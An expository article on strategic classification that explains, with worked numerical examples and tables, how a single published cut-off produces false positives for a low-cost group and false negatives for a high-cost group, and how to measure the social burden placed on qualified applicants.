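# Unequal errors from one classifier when groups face different costs of adjusting their features

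## How people respond to a published classifier

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories using the measured facts about them, called features. A binary classifier has two categories, which are usually acceptance and rejection when the cases are people, as in university admissions or lending. The decision-maker wants to know something that the features reveal only indirectly, such as whether an applicant will manage the degree or a borrower will repay. People for whom the answer is yes are called qualified. Accepting an unqualified person is a false positive, and rejecting a qualified one is a false negative.

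Most methods for building classifiers assume that future cases will resemble the past cases used to build them. This assumption becomes less reliable once people know the rule and care about the result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that chooses pupils by the number of books in their household. That number correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so in theory the school could use it. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread ones. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Strategic classification is the study of decisions made under these conditions. Its early results concern populations in which everyone can change their features equally easily. When this is harder for some groups than for others,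 those results fail, and a single rule makes different errors in different groups.

Published rules of this kind are common in university admissions. The University of Austin, on its page *Your merit earns you UNDERGRADUATE admission*, offers automatic admission to applicants who score 1460 or more on the SAT, a standardised US admissions test, provided they pass an integrity check and meet its other conditions. The University System of Georgia calculates an index as 500 times the high-school grade average, plus 1.06 times the sum of the two SAT section scores, minus 74. Its research universities must set a minimum of at least 2,500. At 2,500, an applicant with a grade average of 3.0 needs an SAT total of about 1,020 and can work out exactly how many more points they need. The usual ways to gain those points are preparation courses and repeat sittings.

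A borrower needs a credit score of at least 580 to make a 3.5% down payment on a mortgage backed by the US Federal Housing Administration, according to the Home Buying Institute, a website for home buyers. The score depends partly on utilisation, the share of available credit that the borrower is using. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, advises keeping utilisation under 30%. A borrower who owes $2,000 against a $5,000 limit is using 40%. Opening a second card with the same limit lowers that to 20% without reducing the debt. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that even creditworthy people routinely open credit lines to improve their scores.

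Hardt and colleagues assume that people know the rule, and they choose it with people's responses in mind. They do not regard keeping the rule secret as a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Regulation also sometimes requires disclosure.

### The order of moves and the payoffs

The standard model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and one or more followers respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to economics, where the leader might be a company that sets its output before its competitors do. Moving first is an advantage, but the leader must be able to predict the followers' response to make full use of it.

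Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied the model to spam filtering. An email provider commits to a filter, and spammers, who can probe it, rewrite their messages. Brückner and Scheffer reasoned that a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what the provider wants. They therefore thought earlier work was too pessimistic when it assumed, as it often did, an adversary trying to do the provider as much harm as possible. The point applies even more strongly to admissions, where both sides gain when a good student gets into a good college.

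For decisions about people, the game runs as follows:

1. The decision-maker publishes a classifier. She knows what adjustments cost, but not any individual's original feature, the score that person had before adjusting anything.
2. Each person looks at the classifier and decides whether to adjust.
3. The classifier accepts or rejects each person on the feature they now present.

The decision-maker wants the outcome to match each person's true qualification, which depends on the original feature. The person wants acceptance at the lowest possible cost. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, write the payoff of someone who starts at x and presents y as

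f(y) − [c(y) − c(x)]

Here f(y) is 1 if the classifier accepts y and 0 if it rejects it. The term in square brackets is the adjustment cost: whatever the person gives up in money, time or effort to get from x to y, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1. Someone who stays put and gets rejected has a payoff of 0. An adjustment is therefore worth making only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 1. (Hardt and colleagues label the two outcomes −1 and 1, which makes acceptance worth 2 and puts the limit at 2. The choice of scale has no effect on the results.)

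When the classifier uses a single score and a cut-off, people already at or above the cut-off do nothing. People a little below it raise their score exactly to the cut-off, since extra points cost something and gain nothing. People far below it also do nothing, because reaching it would cost more than acceptance is worth. Whether someone below the cut-off moves depends on their reach, which is the furthest they will raise a feature to gain acceptance. They reach that limit when the cost equals 1, the value of acceptance.

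The classifier therefore has two cut-offs. The published cut-off is the lowest score it accepts, after any adjustment. The effective cut-off is the lowest score a person can have before adjusting and still end up accepted, and it is lower than the published cut-off by the length of the reach. The decision-maker's errors depend on the effective cut-off, although she chooses the published one.

### Gaming and improvement

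So far the model has treated adjustment as gaming, which changes a feature without making the person more qualified. Some adjustments are improvements, which raise the feature by making the person more qualified. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, contrasts opening extra credit cards with paying off debt, and switching schools for a better class rank with studying harder. A single activity can involve both gaming and improvement. Hu and colleagues use SAT preparation as their example of gaming, but grant that the books and courses also teach some of the exam's content. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) is part of newer work in which a person's true qualification can change along with the feature. The results below depend on the classical model's assumption that true qualification is fixed.

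### Why the published cut-off goes up

Suppose a decision-maker publishes a score and cut-off that correctly separate qualified from unqualified people, without accounting for how people will respond. Every qualified person is accepted without effort. Unqualified people within reach of the cut-off also get in by adjusting their features, so all the errors are false positives.

The decision-maker's remedy is to publish a higher cut-off, set at the highest score that someone who is only just qualified would be willing to reach. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, if people are qualified from τ upwards, the published cut-off σ is the score for which c(σ) − c(τ) = 1. Reaching σ would cost anyone who starts below τ more than 1, so they don't try, while anyone who starts above τ can reach it for less. The effective cut-off is then τ, and there are no false positives or false negatives, so it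 doesn't matter in this case whether the decision-maker minds one kind of error more than the other.

Braverman and Garg (2020) give a small example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. Scores are whole numbers from 1 to 100, applicants with 50 or more are qualified, and admission is worth 1. Raising a score by one point costs a third. A university that publishes a cutoff of 52 classifies everyone correctly. An applicant at 49 would need three more points, at a total cost of exactly 1, and so has nothing to gain by raising their score. Applicants at 50 and 51 are already qualified, but they have to raise their scores to 52, at costs of two-thirds and one-third, only because others might game the test.

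Hardt and colleagues prove a much more general version, for people with many features and a decision-maker who learns only from a sample of labelled cases. Everyone in their model faces the same cost function, which must be separable. In the simplest form of this condition, each possible set of features is assigned a number, and moving from one set to another costs the difference between their numbers, or nothing if the new number is lower. Buying books meets this condition, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

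Everyone who wants to be accepted by a classifier, however complicated it is, will aim for the cheapest set of features that it accepts. A person is therefore accepted exactly when the price of their starting features falls short of that set's price by no more than the limit. This makes the classifier equivalent to a cut-off on price, so the decision-maker loses nothing by considering only cut-offs. Finding the best cut-off is a search over one number. For each candidate, she works out who in her sample would be accepted after adjusting, counts the errors, and keeps the candidate with the fewest. With enough labelled cases, her error rate comes as close as she likes to the lowest that any classifier could achieve against people who respond in this way.

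They also tried the method on 7,076 user posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were far from the true ones. The researchers simulated the gaming, computing responses from cost figures they describe as rather arbitrary. The experiment is evidence that the method tolerates wrong guesses about costs, but it doesn't show how spammers behave.

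The result has limits even when costs are equal. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separability a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement, because it implies that between any two sets of features, moving in at least one direction is free. For a single score, this only means that doing worse costs nothing. It is less plausible when an applicant would have to trade good grades for a good test score. Hardt and colleagues show that without some such condition on costs, no efficient method can get close to the best classifier unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which still uses their game as the basic definition of the field, also treats finding the best classifier as intractable in general.

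Raising the cut-off can also fail simply because the scale has a maximum. Braverman and Garg imagine judging people's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books get cheaper, the required number rises until it exceeds what a study can hold, after which no fixed cut-off works well. Fixed cut-offs also fail if moving between neighbouring scores costs nothing, because people on either side of the cut-off can then swap places.

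### A running example

In this hypothetical example, original scores in groups A and B are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. People whose original score is 0.5 or above are qualified, so half of each group is qualified. The groups differ only in the cost of raising a score. An increase of one unit costs 5 in group A, the low-cost group, and 10 in group B, the high-cost group, and smaller increases cost proportionally less. A member of A will therefore raise their score by at most 0.2, since 5 × 0.2 = 1, and a member of B by at most 0.1.

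For group A alone, if the decision-maker publishes a cut-off of 0.5, the effective cut-off is 0.3. Everyone who starts between 0.3 and 0.5 moves up to 0.5 and is accepted. These people make up 20% of the group and 40% of its unqualified members.

If she publishes a cut-off of 0.7 instead, someone at 0.49 won't adjust, because reaching it would cost 5 × 0.21 = 1.05, more than the benefit of 1. Someone at 0.6 will adjust, at a cost of 0.5, and be accepted. The effective cut-off is therefore 0.5, and there are no errors. (Someone at exactly 0.5 is indifferent, since adjusting would cost exactly 1, but when scores are spread continuously such people make up a zero share of the group.) A published cut-off of 0.8 would raise the effective one to 0.6 and exclude the 10% of the group who start between 0.5 and 0.6, all of whom are qualified.

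The same steps work for group B alone. Its members cannot raise their features as far, so the decision-maker needs a smaller margin, and 0.6 is enough.

| | Group A alone | Group B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of raising a score by one full unit | 5 | 10 |
| Reach | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Effective cut-off if the published one is 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Share of the group wrongly accepted in that case | 20% | 10% |
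| Published cut-off that makes no errors | 0.7 | 0.6 |

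## How one cut-off makes opposite errors in two groups

In the running example, a published cut-off of 0.7 classifies everyone in group A correctly, and a cut-off of 0.6 does the same for group B. A decision-maker who must use one cut-off for everyone cannot use both, and Hu and colleagues work out which errors result. They assume a single cut-off because few decision-makers can openly set different standards for different groups, especially when the law protects the characteristic that defines them. Braverman and Garg add that the decision-maker may not have noticed the groups or the difference in their costs. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) presents the result as evidence that unequal institutions can produce unequal outcomes through a classifier that ignores group membership.

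### The cost condition

Hu and colleagues call one group advantaged and the other disadvantaged, and they define the difference by a condition on costs. For any original score x and any higher score y,

c_A(y) − c_A(x) ≤ c_B(y) − c_B(x)

Raising a score from one level to another costs a member of B at least as much as it costs a member of A. With a single score, this means B's cost curve is at least as steep as A's at every point.

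Whether someone adjusts their features depends on the price of the adjustment, how much of a burden that price is for them, and how much more they value acceptance than rejection. Hu and colleagues show that a difference in any of these can produce the cost condition once the value of acceptance is scaled to 1 for everyone. A preparation course can therefore cost group B more in this sense, even if everyone pays the same price, because the same sum is a greater burden for a poorer family.

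The groups may also differ in their original scores and in the lowest score that counts as qualified, τ_A in one group and τ_B in the other. Hu and colleagues assume that τ_B is no higher than τ_A. They have in mind tests that understate one group's preparation, and they cite research that found SAT scores skewed by race, apart from any effect of access to test preparation. They add that they do not mean the groups differ in ability. The running example sets both τ_A and τ_B to 0.5, so cost is the only difference between the groups.

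The decision-maker in this model knows each group's cost curve, true cut-off and distribution of original scores, so her errors do not come from poor data about the groups.

### The range of sensible cut-offs

Hu and colleagues write the two group-perfect cut-offs, which make no errors when the decision-maker faces that group alone, as

σ_A = c_A⁻¹(c_A(τ_A) + 1)

σ_B = c_B⁻¹(c_B(τ_B) + 1)

σ_A is the score at which A's cost curve equals its value at τ_A plus 1, the value of acceptance. In the running example, A's curve is 5x and τ_A is 0.5, so the curve's value at τ_A is 2.5. Adding 1 gives 3.5, which the curve reaches at σ_A = 0.7, as before.

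σ_B can never be higher than σ_A. Imagine a member of B who starts at τ_A. By the cost condition they can climb no further than a member of A who starts at the same place, so they cannot get past σ_A. A member of B who starts at τ_B starts no higher than that, and ends up no higher either.

She has no reason to publish a cut-off outside the range from σ_B to σ_A. If she publishes 0.55 in the running example, the effective cut-offs are 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, and she wrongly accepts 15% of A and 5% of B. Raising the published cut-off to 0.6 reduces those errors to 10% and zero without rejecting anyone qualified. If she publishes 0.75, the effective cut-offs are 0.55 and 0.65, and she wrongly rejects 5% of A and 15% of B. Lowering the published cut-off to 0.7 reduces those errors to zero and 10% without accepting anyone unqualified.

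Both moves are improvements however she weighs false positives against false negatives. Within the range, no move is always an improvement, because any move that removes errors in one group adds errors in the other. Hu and colleagues call the cut-offs in this range undominated.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

For a published cut-off σ, the effective cut-offs are

ℓ_A(σ) = c_A⁻¹(c_A(σ) − 1)

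ℓ_B(σ) = c_B⁻¹(c_B(σ) − 1)

or zero, if the subtraction would take them off the bottom of the scale. These formulas run the earlier calculation backwards.

Any σ in the sensible range is at or below σ_A, so A's effective cut-off, ℓ_A(σ), is at or below τ_A. The classifier accepts every qualified member of A, along with the unqualified members between ℓ_A(σ) and τ_A, so all its errors in A are false positives. The same σ is at or above σ_B, so B's effective cut-off, ℓ_B(σ), is at or above τ_B. The classifier rejects every unqualified member of B, along with the qualified members between τ_B and ℓ_B(σ), so all its errors in B are false negatives.

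In the running example, a published cut-off of 0.65 gives effective cut-offs of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. The decision-maker accepts 10% of the unqualified members of A and rejects 10% of the qualified members of B. Overall, she accepts 55% of A and 45% of B, although half of each group is qualified.

The rule can also accept one person and reject another who started higher. A member of A who starts at 0.46 needs another 0.19, which costs 0.95, so they make the change and the classifier accepts them. A member of B who starts at 0.54 needs only 0.11, but this costs 1.10, so they don't make the change and the classifier rejects them.

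Looking more closely at the presented scores doesn't help, because after everyone has adjusted, many people score exactly 0.65, and a single rule has to treat them all alike. They are the fifth of group A that started between 0.45 and 0.65 and the tenth of group B that started between 0.55 and 0.65. If the groups are the same size, one in six of these people is unqualified, and all of the unqualified ones come from A.

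The decision-maker's total penalty for a cut-off σ in the range is

C_FN · p_B · P_B[τ_B ≤ x < ℓ_B(σ)] + C_FP · p_A · P_A[ℓ_A(σ) ≤ x < τ_A]

C_FN and C_FP are the penalties she attaches to a false negative and a false positive, p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the applicants, and the remaining factors are the shares of each group that she misclassifies. The penalties and group sizes affect where in the range she sets the cut-off, but not the direction of the errors. If the groups in the running example are equally large and she minds false negatives even slightly more than false positives, she sets the cut-off at 0.6, the bottom of the range. She then makes no mistakes about B and accepts 20% of the unqualified members of A.

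Podimata summarises the result as only false negatives for the disadvantaged group and only false positives for the advantaged one. The two kinds of error don't always occur together. At σ_A the decision-maker's only errors are rejecting qualified members of B, and at σ_B her only errors are accepting unqualified members of A. Under many conditions she prefers one of these two cut-offs.

### Which end of the range she chooses

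Hu and colleagues cannot say in general where in the range the best cut-off lies, but their Proposition 3 solves a special case. In that case, original scores in both groups are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, A's costs are a fixed fraction of B's, the groups are equally large, and both kinds of error carry the same penalty. The decision-maker then wants as few errors as possible, and her choice of cut-off depends on the curvature of the cost function.

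- If costs are strictly concave, so that each further point is cheaper than the last, she chooses σ_B.
- If costs are strictly convex, so that each further point is dearer than the last, she chooses σ_A.
- If costs are linear, every cut-off in the range produces the same number of errors and she is indifferent.

When the published cut-off σ rises slightly, both effective cut-offs rise, but by different amounts. People at the margin must now climb further at the top, where each extra point costs c′(σ). The climb is then worthwhile only for those who start higher, which saves them c′(ℓ) per point at the bottom. Each group's effective cut-off ℓ therefore rises by c′(σ)/c′(ℓ) for each point added to the published one. The fixed fraction between the two groups' costs cancels out of this ratio, so the groups differ only in where ℓ lies, and A's is lower.

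With concave costs, the cost curve is steeper at lower feature values, so raising the cut-off raises A's effective cut-off more slowly than B's. Each increase turns away more qualified members of B than unqualified members of A, so the person setting the cut-off does best to choose the bottom of the range. With convex costs, the curve is flatter at lower values, so each increase turns away more unqualified members of A than qualified members of B, and she does best to choose the top.

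Three versions of the running example show the size of the effect. In each, A's costs are half of B's, and the percentages are shares of the whole group.

| B's cost curve | σ_B | σ_A | Share of A wrongly accepted at σ_B | Share of B wrongly rejected at σ_A | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10√x (concave) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 13.1% | 15.1% | σ_B |
| 10x (linear) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 10.0% | 10.0% | indifferent |
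| 10x² (convex) | 0.59 | 0.67 | 11.3% | 9.2% | σ_A |

Convex costs seem more plausible for a test, where the first gains come from learning the format and later ones take more work. If so, a decision-maker who faces two equal groups and gives both kinds of error equal weight will choose the cut-off at which the only errors are rejections of qualified members of B.

But curvature has a small effect in these examples, about two percentage points, and a moderate difference in group size outweighs it. If A made up only 40% of the applicants, the decision-maker with convex costs would switch to σ_B. If A made up 60%, the one with concave costs would switch to σ_A.

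### Several features

Most decisions rest on more than one feature. Hu and colleagues extend the result to any number of features, assuming linear costs, which means that raising feature i by one unit costs a fixed amount c_i. For every feature, this amount is at least as high in B as in A. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight g_i, adds up the results, and accepts totals of g_0 or more.

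The lowest-cost way to reach g_0 is to raise the feature with the highest ratio g_i/c_i, the weight gained per unit of cost. Hu and colleagues call this the "bang for your buck" principle. If several features tie for the highest ratio, any mix of them works equally well. Nobody takes on a cost above 1, so the highest ratio is also the most a person can add to their total, and this single number describes a group's reach however many features there are.

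Suppose a college adds 0.6 times a test score to 0.4 times a grade average, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the test score by a full unit costs 3 for members of A and 6 for members of B, while raising grades by a full unit costs 8 for both. For A, each unit of cost adds 0.6/3 = 0.2 to the total if spent on the test and 0.4/8 = 0.05 if spent on grades, so members of A work only on the test and can add up to 0.2. Members of B also work only on the test, but can add at most 0.1. If people with an original total of 0.5 or more are qualified, the group-perfect cut-offs are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, just as with one score (ignoring people who would reach the top of the test's scale).

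The groups may adjust different features. If raising the test score cost B 15 rather than 6, the yield from raising it would drop to 0.04, and members of B would work on their grades instead. Their reach would then be only 0.05.

Group B's best ratio is never better than group A's, because no feature is easier for B to adjust. Hu and colleagues prove that each group has a classifier that is perfect for it, and that no undominated classifier makes false negatives in A or false positives in B.

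To prove the claim about group A, suppose a classifier rejects some qualified members of A. A new classifier could accept everything the old one accepts, plus everything A's perfect classifier accepts. The addition lets in no unqualified members of A, because A's perfect classifier makes no mistakes about them. It lets in no unqualified members of B either, because B's perfect classifier rejects them and is at least as lenient as A's. The new classifier therefore accepts the qualified members of A that the old one rejected and adds no errors, so the old one was not a sensible choice. A similar argument rules out false positives in B.

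### Group size and who bears more of the errors

With linear costs and uniform scores, the decision-maker is indifferent when the groups are of equal size, so any difference in size determines her choice. Suppose A makes up 70% of the applicants in the running example, and both errors carry the same penalty. At 0.6 she would wrongly accept 10% of A, which is 7% of all applicants. At 0.7 she would wrongly reject 10% of B, which is 3% of all applicants. She therefore publishes 0.7 and rejects 20% of the qualified members of B. If B makes up 70% instead, she publishes 0.6 for the same reason and accepts 20% of the unqualified members of A.

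| Group A's share of applicants | Cut-off with the fewest errors | Unqualified A accepted | Qualified B rejected | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 20% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | any from 0.6 to 0.7 (figures for 0.65) | 10% | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0% | 20% | 100% | 90% |

The smaller group gets the less accurate decisions, whether it is the low-cost or the high-cost group. Braverman and Garg prove a result of this form (Theorem 3) in a different setting.

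Their original scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation t, the same in both groups. Qualification is a matter of probability. A person's chance of being qualified rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of −d to 1 at a score of d, and is one-half at the average score. The decision-maker would ideally accept everyone above average, so the ideal effective cut-off is 0. Each group has a constant cost per point and therefore a fixed reach. If e is a group's effective cut-off, the accuracy of the decisions about that group is very nearly

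1/2 + [t / (√(2π) · d)] · exp(−e² / 2t²)

A group's accuracy is highest when its effective cut-off, e, is 0, and falls equally on either side. The decision-maker chooses the published cut-off that maximises the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by group size. This choice puts one group's effective cut-off above 0 and the other's below.

At that point, a small shift in the cut-off helps one group as much as it hurts the other, weighted by group size. Each group's accuracy is almost flat near its peak and falls more and more steeply up to one standard deviation away. For the effects to balance, the smaller group must be further from its peak, where a shift affects each member more. Braverman and Garg therefore assume that the groups' reaches differ by at most one standard deviation of the scores, a condition they describe as the groups being different but not extremely different.

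An example calculated from their formula shows how this fits with Hu and colleagues' result. Suppose the majority makes up 70% of the applicants, the two reaches differ by half a standard deviation, and d is ten times t. If the minority has the lower costs, its effective cut-off is about 0.36 standard deviations below the average, and the decision-maker accepts 64% of the minority. If the minority has the higher costs, its effective cut-off is the same distance above the average, and she accepts 36%. In both cases, the ideal acceptance rate is 50%, and her decisions are 53.7% accurate for the minority and 53.9% accurate for the majority.

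The two theorems are therefore compatible. Group size determines which group bears more of the errors, and cost determines which kind of error it bears. The low-cost group's effective cut-off is too low and the high-cost group's is too high, whichever of them is larger. (In Braverman and Garg's setting even the ideal cut-off makes errors of both kinds, because a score only gives the odds that a person is qualified. A low effective cut-off adds false positives and removes some false negatives, and a high one does the opposite.)

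The calculation also shows that no rule does much better than a coin toss in their example. The example requires d to be much larger than t, which gives most applicants a fairly even chance of being qualified. The theorem establishes which group is classified less accurately, but the gap in accuracy can be a fraction of a percentage point even when the groups' acceptance rates are far apart.

### Accuracy gaps and the direction of error

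Braverman and Garg measure unfairness by the difference between the two groups' accuracies, and they describe the minority as "at a disadvantage" whether its costs are higher or lower. That description fits a high-cost minority, because the decision-maker rejects qualified members. It is hard to apply to a low-cost minority, whose accuracy is lower because unqualified members are accepted. Within the model these acceptances are gains, since acceptance is worth 1 to everybody, although a borrower who later defaults might not consider the loan a gain.

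The opposite problem arises when the groups are equally large. Braverman and Garg note that the best single cut-off then lies midway between the two groups' ideal cut-offs, so the accuracies are equal and the cut-off is fair by their measure. The running example shows this at a cut-off of 0.65, where accuracy is 95% in both groups, yet every error favours A or harms B.

Errors can differ much more than this between groups with equal accuracy. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, imagine two men and two women who apply for loans, of whom one man and one woman can repay. A classifier that approves both men and refuses both women is right half the time for each sex. In their medical example, a triage system is 85% accurate for every group, but all its errors in one group are routine cases that it marks as urgent,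 while in another they are emergencies that it marks as routine.

Overall accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, which makes sense only if they do equal harm. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, says that equal accuracy amounts to equal treatment of the groups provided the two errors are equally harmful. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) rejects the measure for predicting child maltreatment, because missing a child at risk does more damage than flagging one who is safe. In admissions or lending, the two errors might well be equally bad for the decision-maker, but not for applicants, since one gives a person something they want and the other withholds it.

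The distinction matters for newer work that uses group error rates to choose a classifier. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives each group its own cost function and seeks the classifier that minimizes the highest group error rate. The group with the highest rate counts as worse off, whichever kind of error it has. In the running example, when B makes up 70% of the applicants and the published cut-off is 0.6, A has the higher error rate, although all of its errors are undeserved acceptances. The minimax criterion would raise the cut-off to 0.65, where each group has an error rate of 5%. This would harm B, because 10% of its qualified members, all of whom were accepted at 0.6, would be rejected.

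## What qualified people must pay to be accepted

An error count doesn't distinguish between qualified people who are accepted as they are and those who must first raise their scores. In the running example, a published cut-off of 0.7 admits every qualified member of group A, but those who start below 0.7 must raise their scores to reach it. For someone who starts at 0.51, the cost of doing so is 0.95, while acceptance is worth 1. Milli and colleagues argue that earlier work on strategic classification considered only the decision-maker's interests and ignored this cost, and they propose a way to measure it.

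### Social burden

They start from the probability that a person with features x is qualified, which they call the outcome likelihood:

ℓ(x) = P(y = 1 | x)

Here y is 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one. The costs of changing features are outcome-monotonic if they meet two conditions. Moving to features with the same or a lower probability that y = 1 costs nothing. Moving to features with a higher probability always costs something, and it costs more the lower the starting probability and the higher the final one. If the only feature is a single score, people with higher scores are more likely to be qualified, and larger increases in score cost more.

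The running example fits the definition only as a limiting case, because its likelihood jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 0.5. One can think of this likelihood as rising very slowly on either side of 0.5 and very steeply at 0.5.

The burden of a classifier f on one person is the cost of reaching the cheapest features that f accepts:

b_f(x) = min c(x, x′), taken over all x′ with f(x′) = 1

For people whom f already accepts, this is zero. The social burden is the average over qualified people:

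B(f) = E[b_f(x) | y = 1]

The average includes people who would not adjust their features to be accepted. A member of group B who starts at 0.5 would face a cost of 2 to reach a cut-off of 0.7, but acceptance is worth only 1 to them. The measure counts the full 2 even though they would not make the change.

In the running example, the original scores of qualified people are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. At a cut-off of 0.7, two-fifths of them fall short, by 0.1 on average. Making up this shortfall would cost a member of A 0.5 on average, so A's social burden is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For any published cut-off σ of 0.5 or more, the burden is 5(σ − 0.5)² for A and 10(σ − 0.5)² for B. The social gap is the difference between these two burdens.

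| Published cut-off | Social burden, A | Social burden, B | Social gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.1125 | 0.225 | 0.1125 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Within each group, what qualified people pay varies widely around these averages. At a cut-off of 0.7, three-fifths of A's qualified members pay nothing, while those who start just above 0.5 pay almost as much as acceptance is worth to them. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) treats this as a general fault of fixed cut-offs, since two people with similar qualifications can pay different amounts for the same decision.

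### The trade-off between accuracy and burden

Milli and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that a decision-maker who becomes more accurate by anticipating gaming also increases the social burden. They assume that costs are outcome-monotonic and the same for everyone.

Under such costs, every classifier is equivalent to a cut-off on the outcome likelihood, for the same reason that Hardt and colleagues' separable costs make every classifier equivalent to a cut-off on cost.

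If nobody gamed, the most accurate cut-off would be τ₀ = 0.5, which accepts everyone with at least an even chance of being qualified. With gaming, some people below 0.5 get in too. As the decision-maker raises the cut-off, she rejects the least likely of them first, and her accuracy improves as long as the people she rejects have less than an even chance of being qualified. Accuracy peaks at τ*, the cut-off that someone with exactly an even chance could reach at a cost of 1. Beyond τ*, she rejects people who are probably qualified, and her accuracy falls.

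Raising the cut-off never lowers the social burden, because it never lowers anyone's cost of being accepted. If accuracy has changed, at least one person must have lost their acceptance, and that person now faces a higher cost. Milli and colleagues assume that everyone has some chance of being qualified, so this person's cost counts in the average and the social burden strictly increases.

For group A alone, τ₀ corresponds to a published score of 0.5 and τ* to 0.7. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 increases accuracy from 80% to 90% and adds 0.05 to the burden. Raising it again to 0.7 increases accuracy to 100% but adds 0.15 to the burden, three times as much for the same improvement. The second increase adds more because it puts more qualified people below the cut-off and also increases the burden on those already below it.

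The decision-maker can choose any cut-off between τ₀, which ignores gaming, and τ*, which fully pre-empts it. Much of the earlier research considered only these two extremes. Milli and colleagues think the right choice will usually lie between them, and they describe cases where it might:

- A university might stop requiring a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the scores barely improve its decisions.
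- After a disaster, the "qualified" people are those who need help, and changing their features may be very expensive for them. An aid agency with limited resources still cannot afford to ignore gaming, because every false positive uses up help that someone else needs.
- People may take time to learn how a classifier works. Self-published romance authors, for example, traded advice in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A decision-maker could start at τ₀ and move towards τ* as such knowledge spreads.

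They also make a game-theoretic case for the middle of the range, using Nash equilibrium instead of the Stackelberg solution. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. If costs are continuous and every likelihood occurs in the population, the equilibrium cut-offs form a range that starts at or above τ₀ and ends at τ*.

For group A alone, the equilibrium cut-offs run from 0.6 to 0.7. When the cut-off is 0.6, the people who move up to it start between 0.4 and 0.6. Half of them are qualified, so the decision-maker would gain nothing by rejecting them all. At 0.55, only a quarter of those who moved up would be qualified, so she would do better to reject them. The equilibrium at 0.6 is less accurate than the one at 0.7, but it imposes only a quarter of the burden.

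When two equally large groups face different costs, the decision-maker can sometimes reduce the burden on qualified people without losing accuracy. Every cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 misclassifies 5% of applicants, but the average burden on qualified people is 0.075 at 0.6 and 0.3 at 0.7. If she gives the burden any weight, she should prefer 0.6 to any higher cut-off. Accuracy and burden conflict again when group A makes up 70% of the applicants. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 then raises accuracy from 93% to 97% but quadruples the burden on each group.

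### Equally accurate classifiers with different burdens

Outcome-monotonic costs reduce any number of features to a single scale. When costs take other forms, classifiers with similar accuracy can impose quite different burdens, so a decision-maker can look for one that burdens qualified people less.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, added a penalty for social burden to the training of a classifier that predicts credit-card default. A mild penalty reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. They also give a simple case in which accuracy is a poor guide to how people fare. Qualified and unqualified people start with almost the same features, and the cut-off is so high that only the qualified find it worth reaching. The classifier makes no mistakes, but the qualified people spend nearly all they gain from acceptance on reaching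 the cut-off.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study a decision-maker who publishes a set of possible classifiers and keeps the actual one private. They measure burden as a person's cost of ensuring that every classifier in the set would accept them. In models that predict employment from US survey data, burden varied widely at any given level of accuracy. It did not simply rise with accuracy, but tended to be highest at middling accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate models.

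Both experiments used real data but simulated how people respond. They are good evidence that a classifier can be less burdensome at the same accuracy, but weaker evidence of how much a real lender could reduce the burden on its applicants.

### Where the social gap comes from

Milli and colleagues identify two kinds of disadvantage that produce a social gap under a single rule. The first is in cost. Suppose that the qualified members of both groups have the same distribution of original features, and that every adjustment costs B κ times what it costs A, with κ greater than 1. (Hu and colleagues' cost condition is looser, since it lets this ratio vary from one adjustment to another.) A single rule accepts the same features from both groups, and multiplying every cost by κ does not change which of those features is cheapest to reach. For anyone who starts at x, therefore,

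b_B(x) = κ · b_A(x)

Averaging over qualified people gives

B_B = κ · B_A

and subtracting A's burden gives the social gap:

G = B_B − B_A = (κ − 1) · B_A

This is Theorem 4.2. A's burden never falls as the cut-off rises, so the gap never narrows. In the running example κ is 2, so the gap in the table equals A's burden in every row. If B's costs were three times A's, the gap would be twice A's burden.

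Even if everyone faces the same costs, a group can also be at a disadvantage when its qualified members tend to have features that make them look less qualified than those of the other group. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Errors suggest carelessness among native speakers, but a careful non-native speaker may make them for a different reason and so look like a weaker candidate than they are. A classifier can also mark down a group's qualified members when a smaller share of that group is qualified and a feature such as a postcode indicates who belongs to it.

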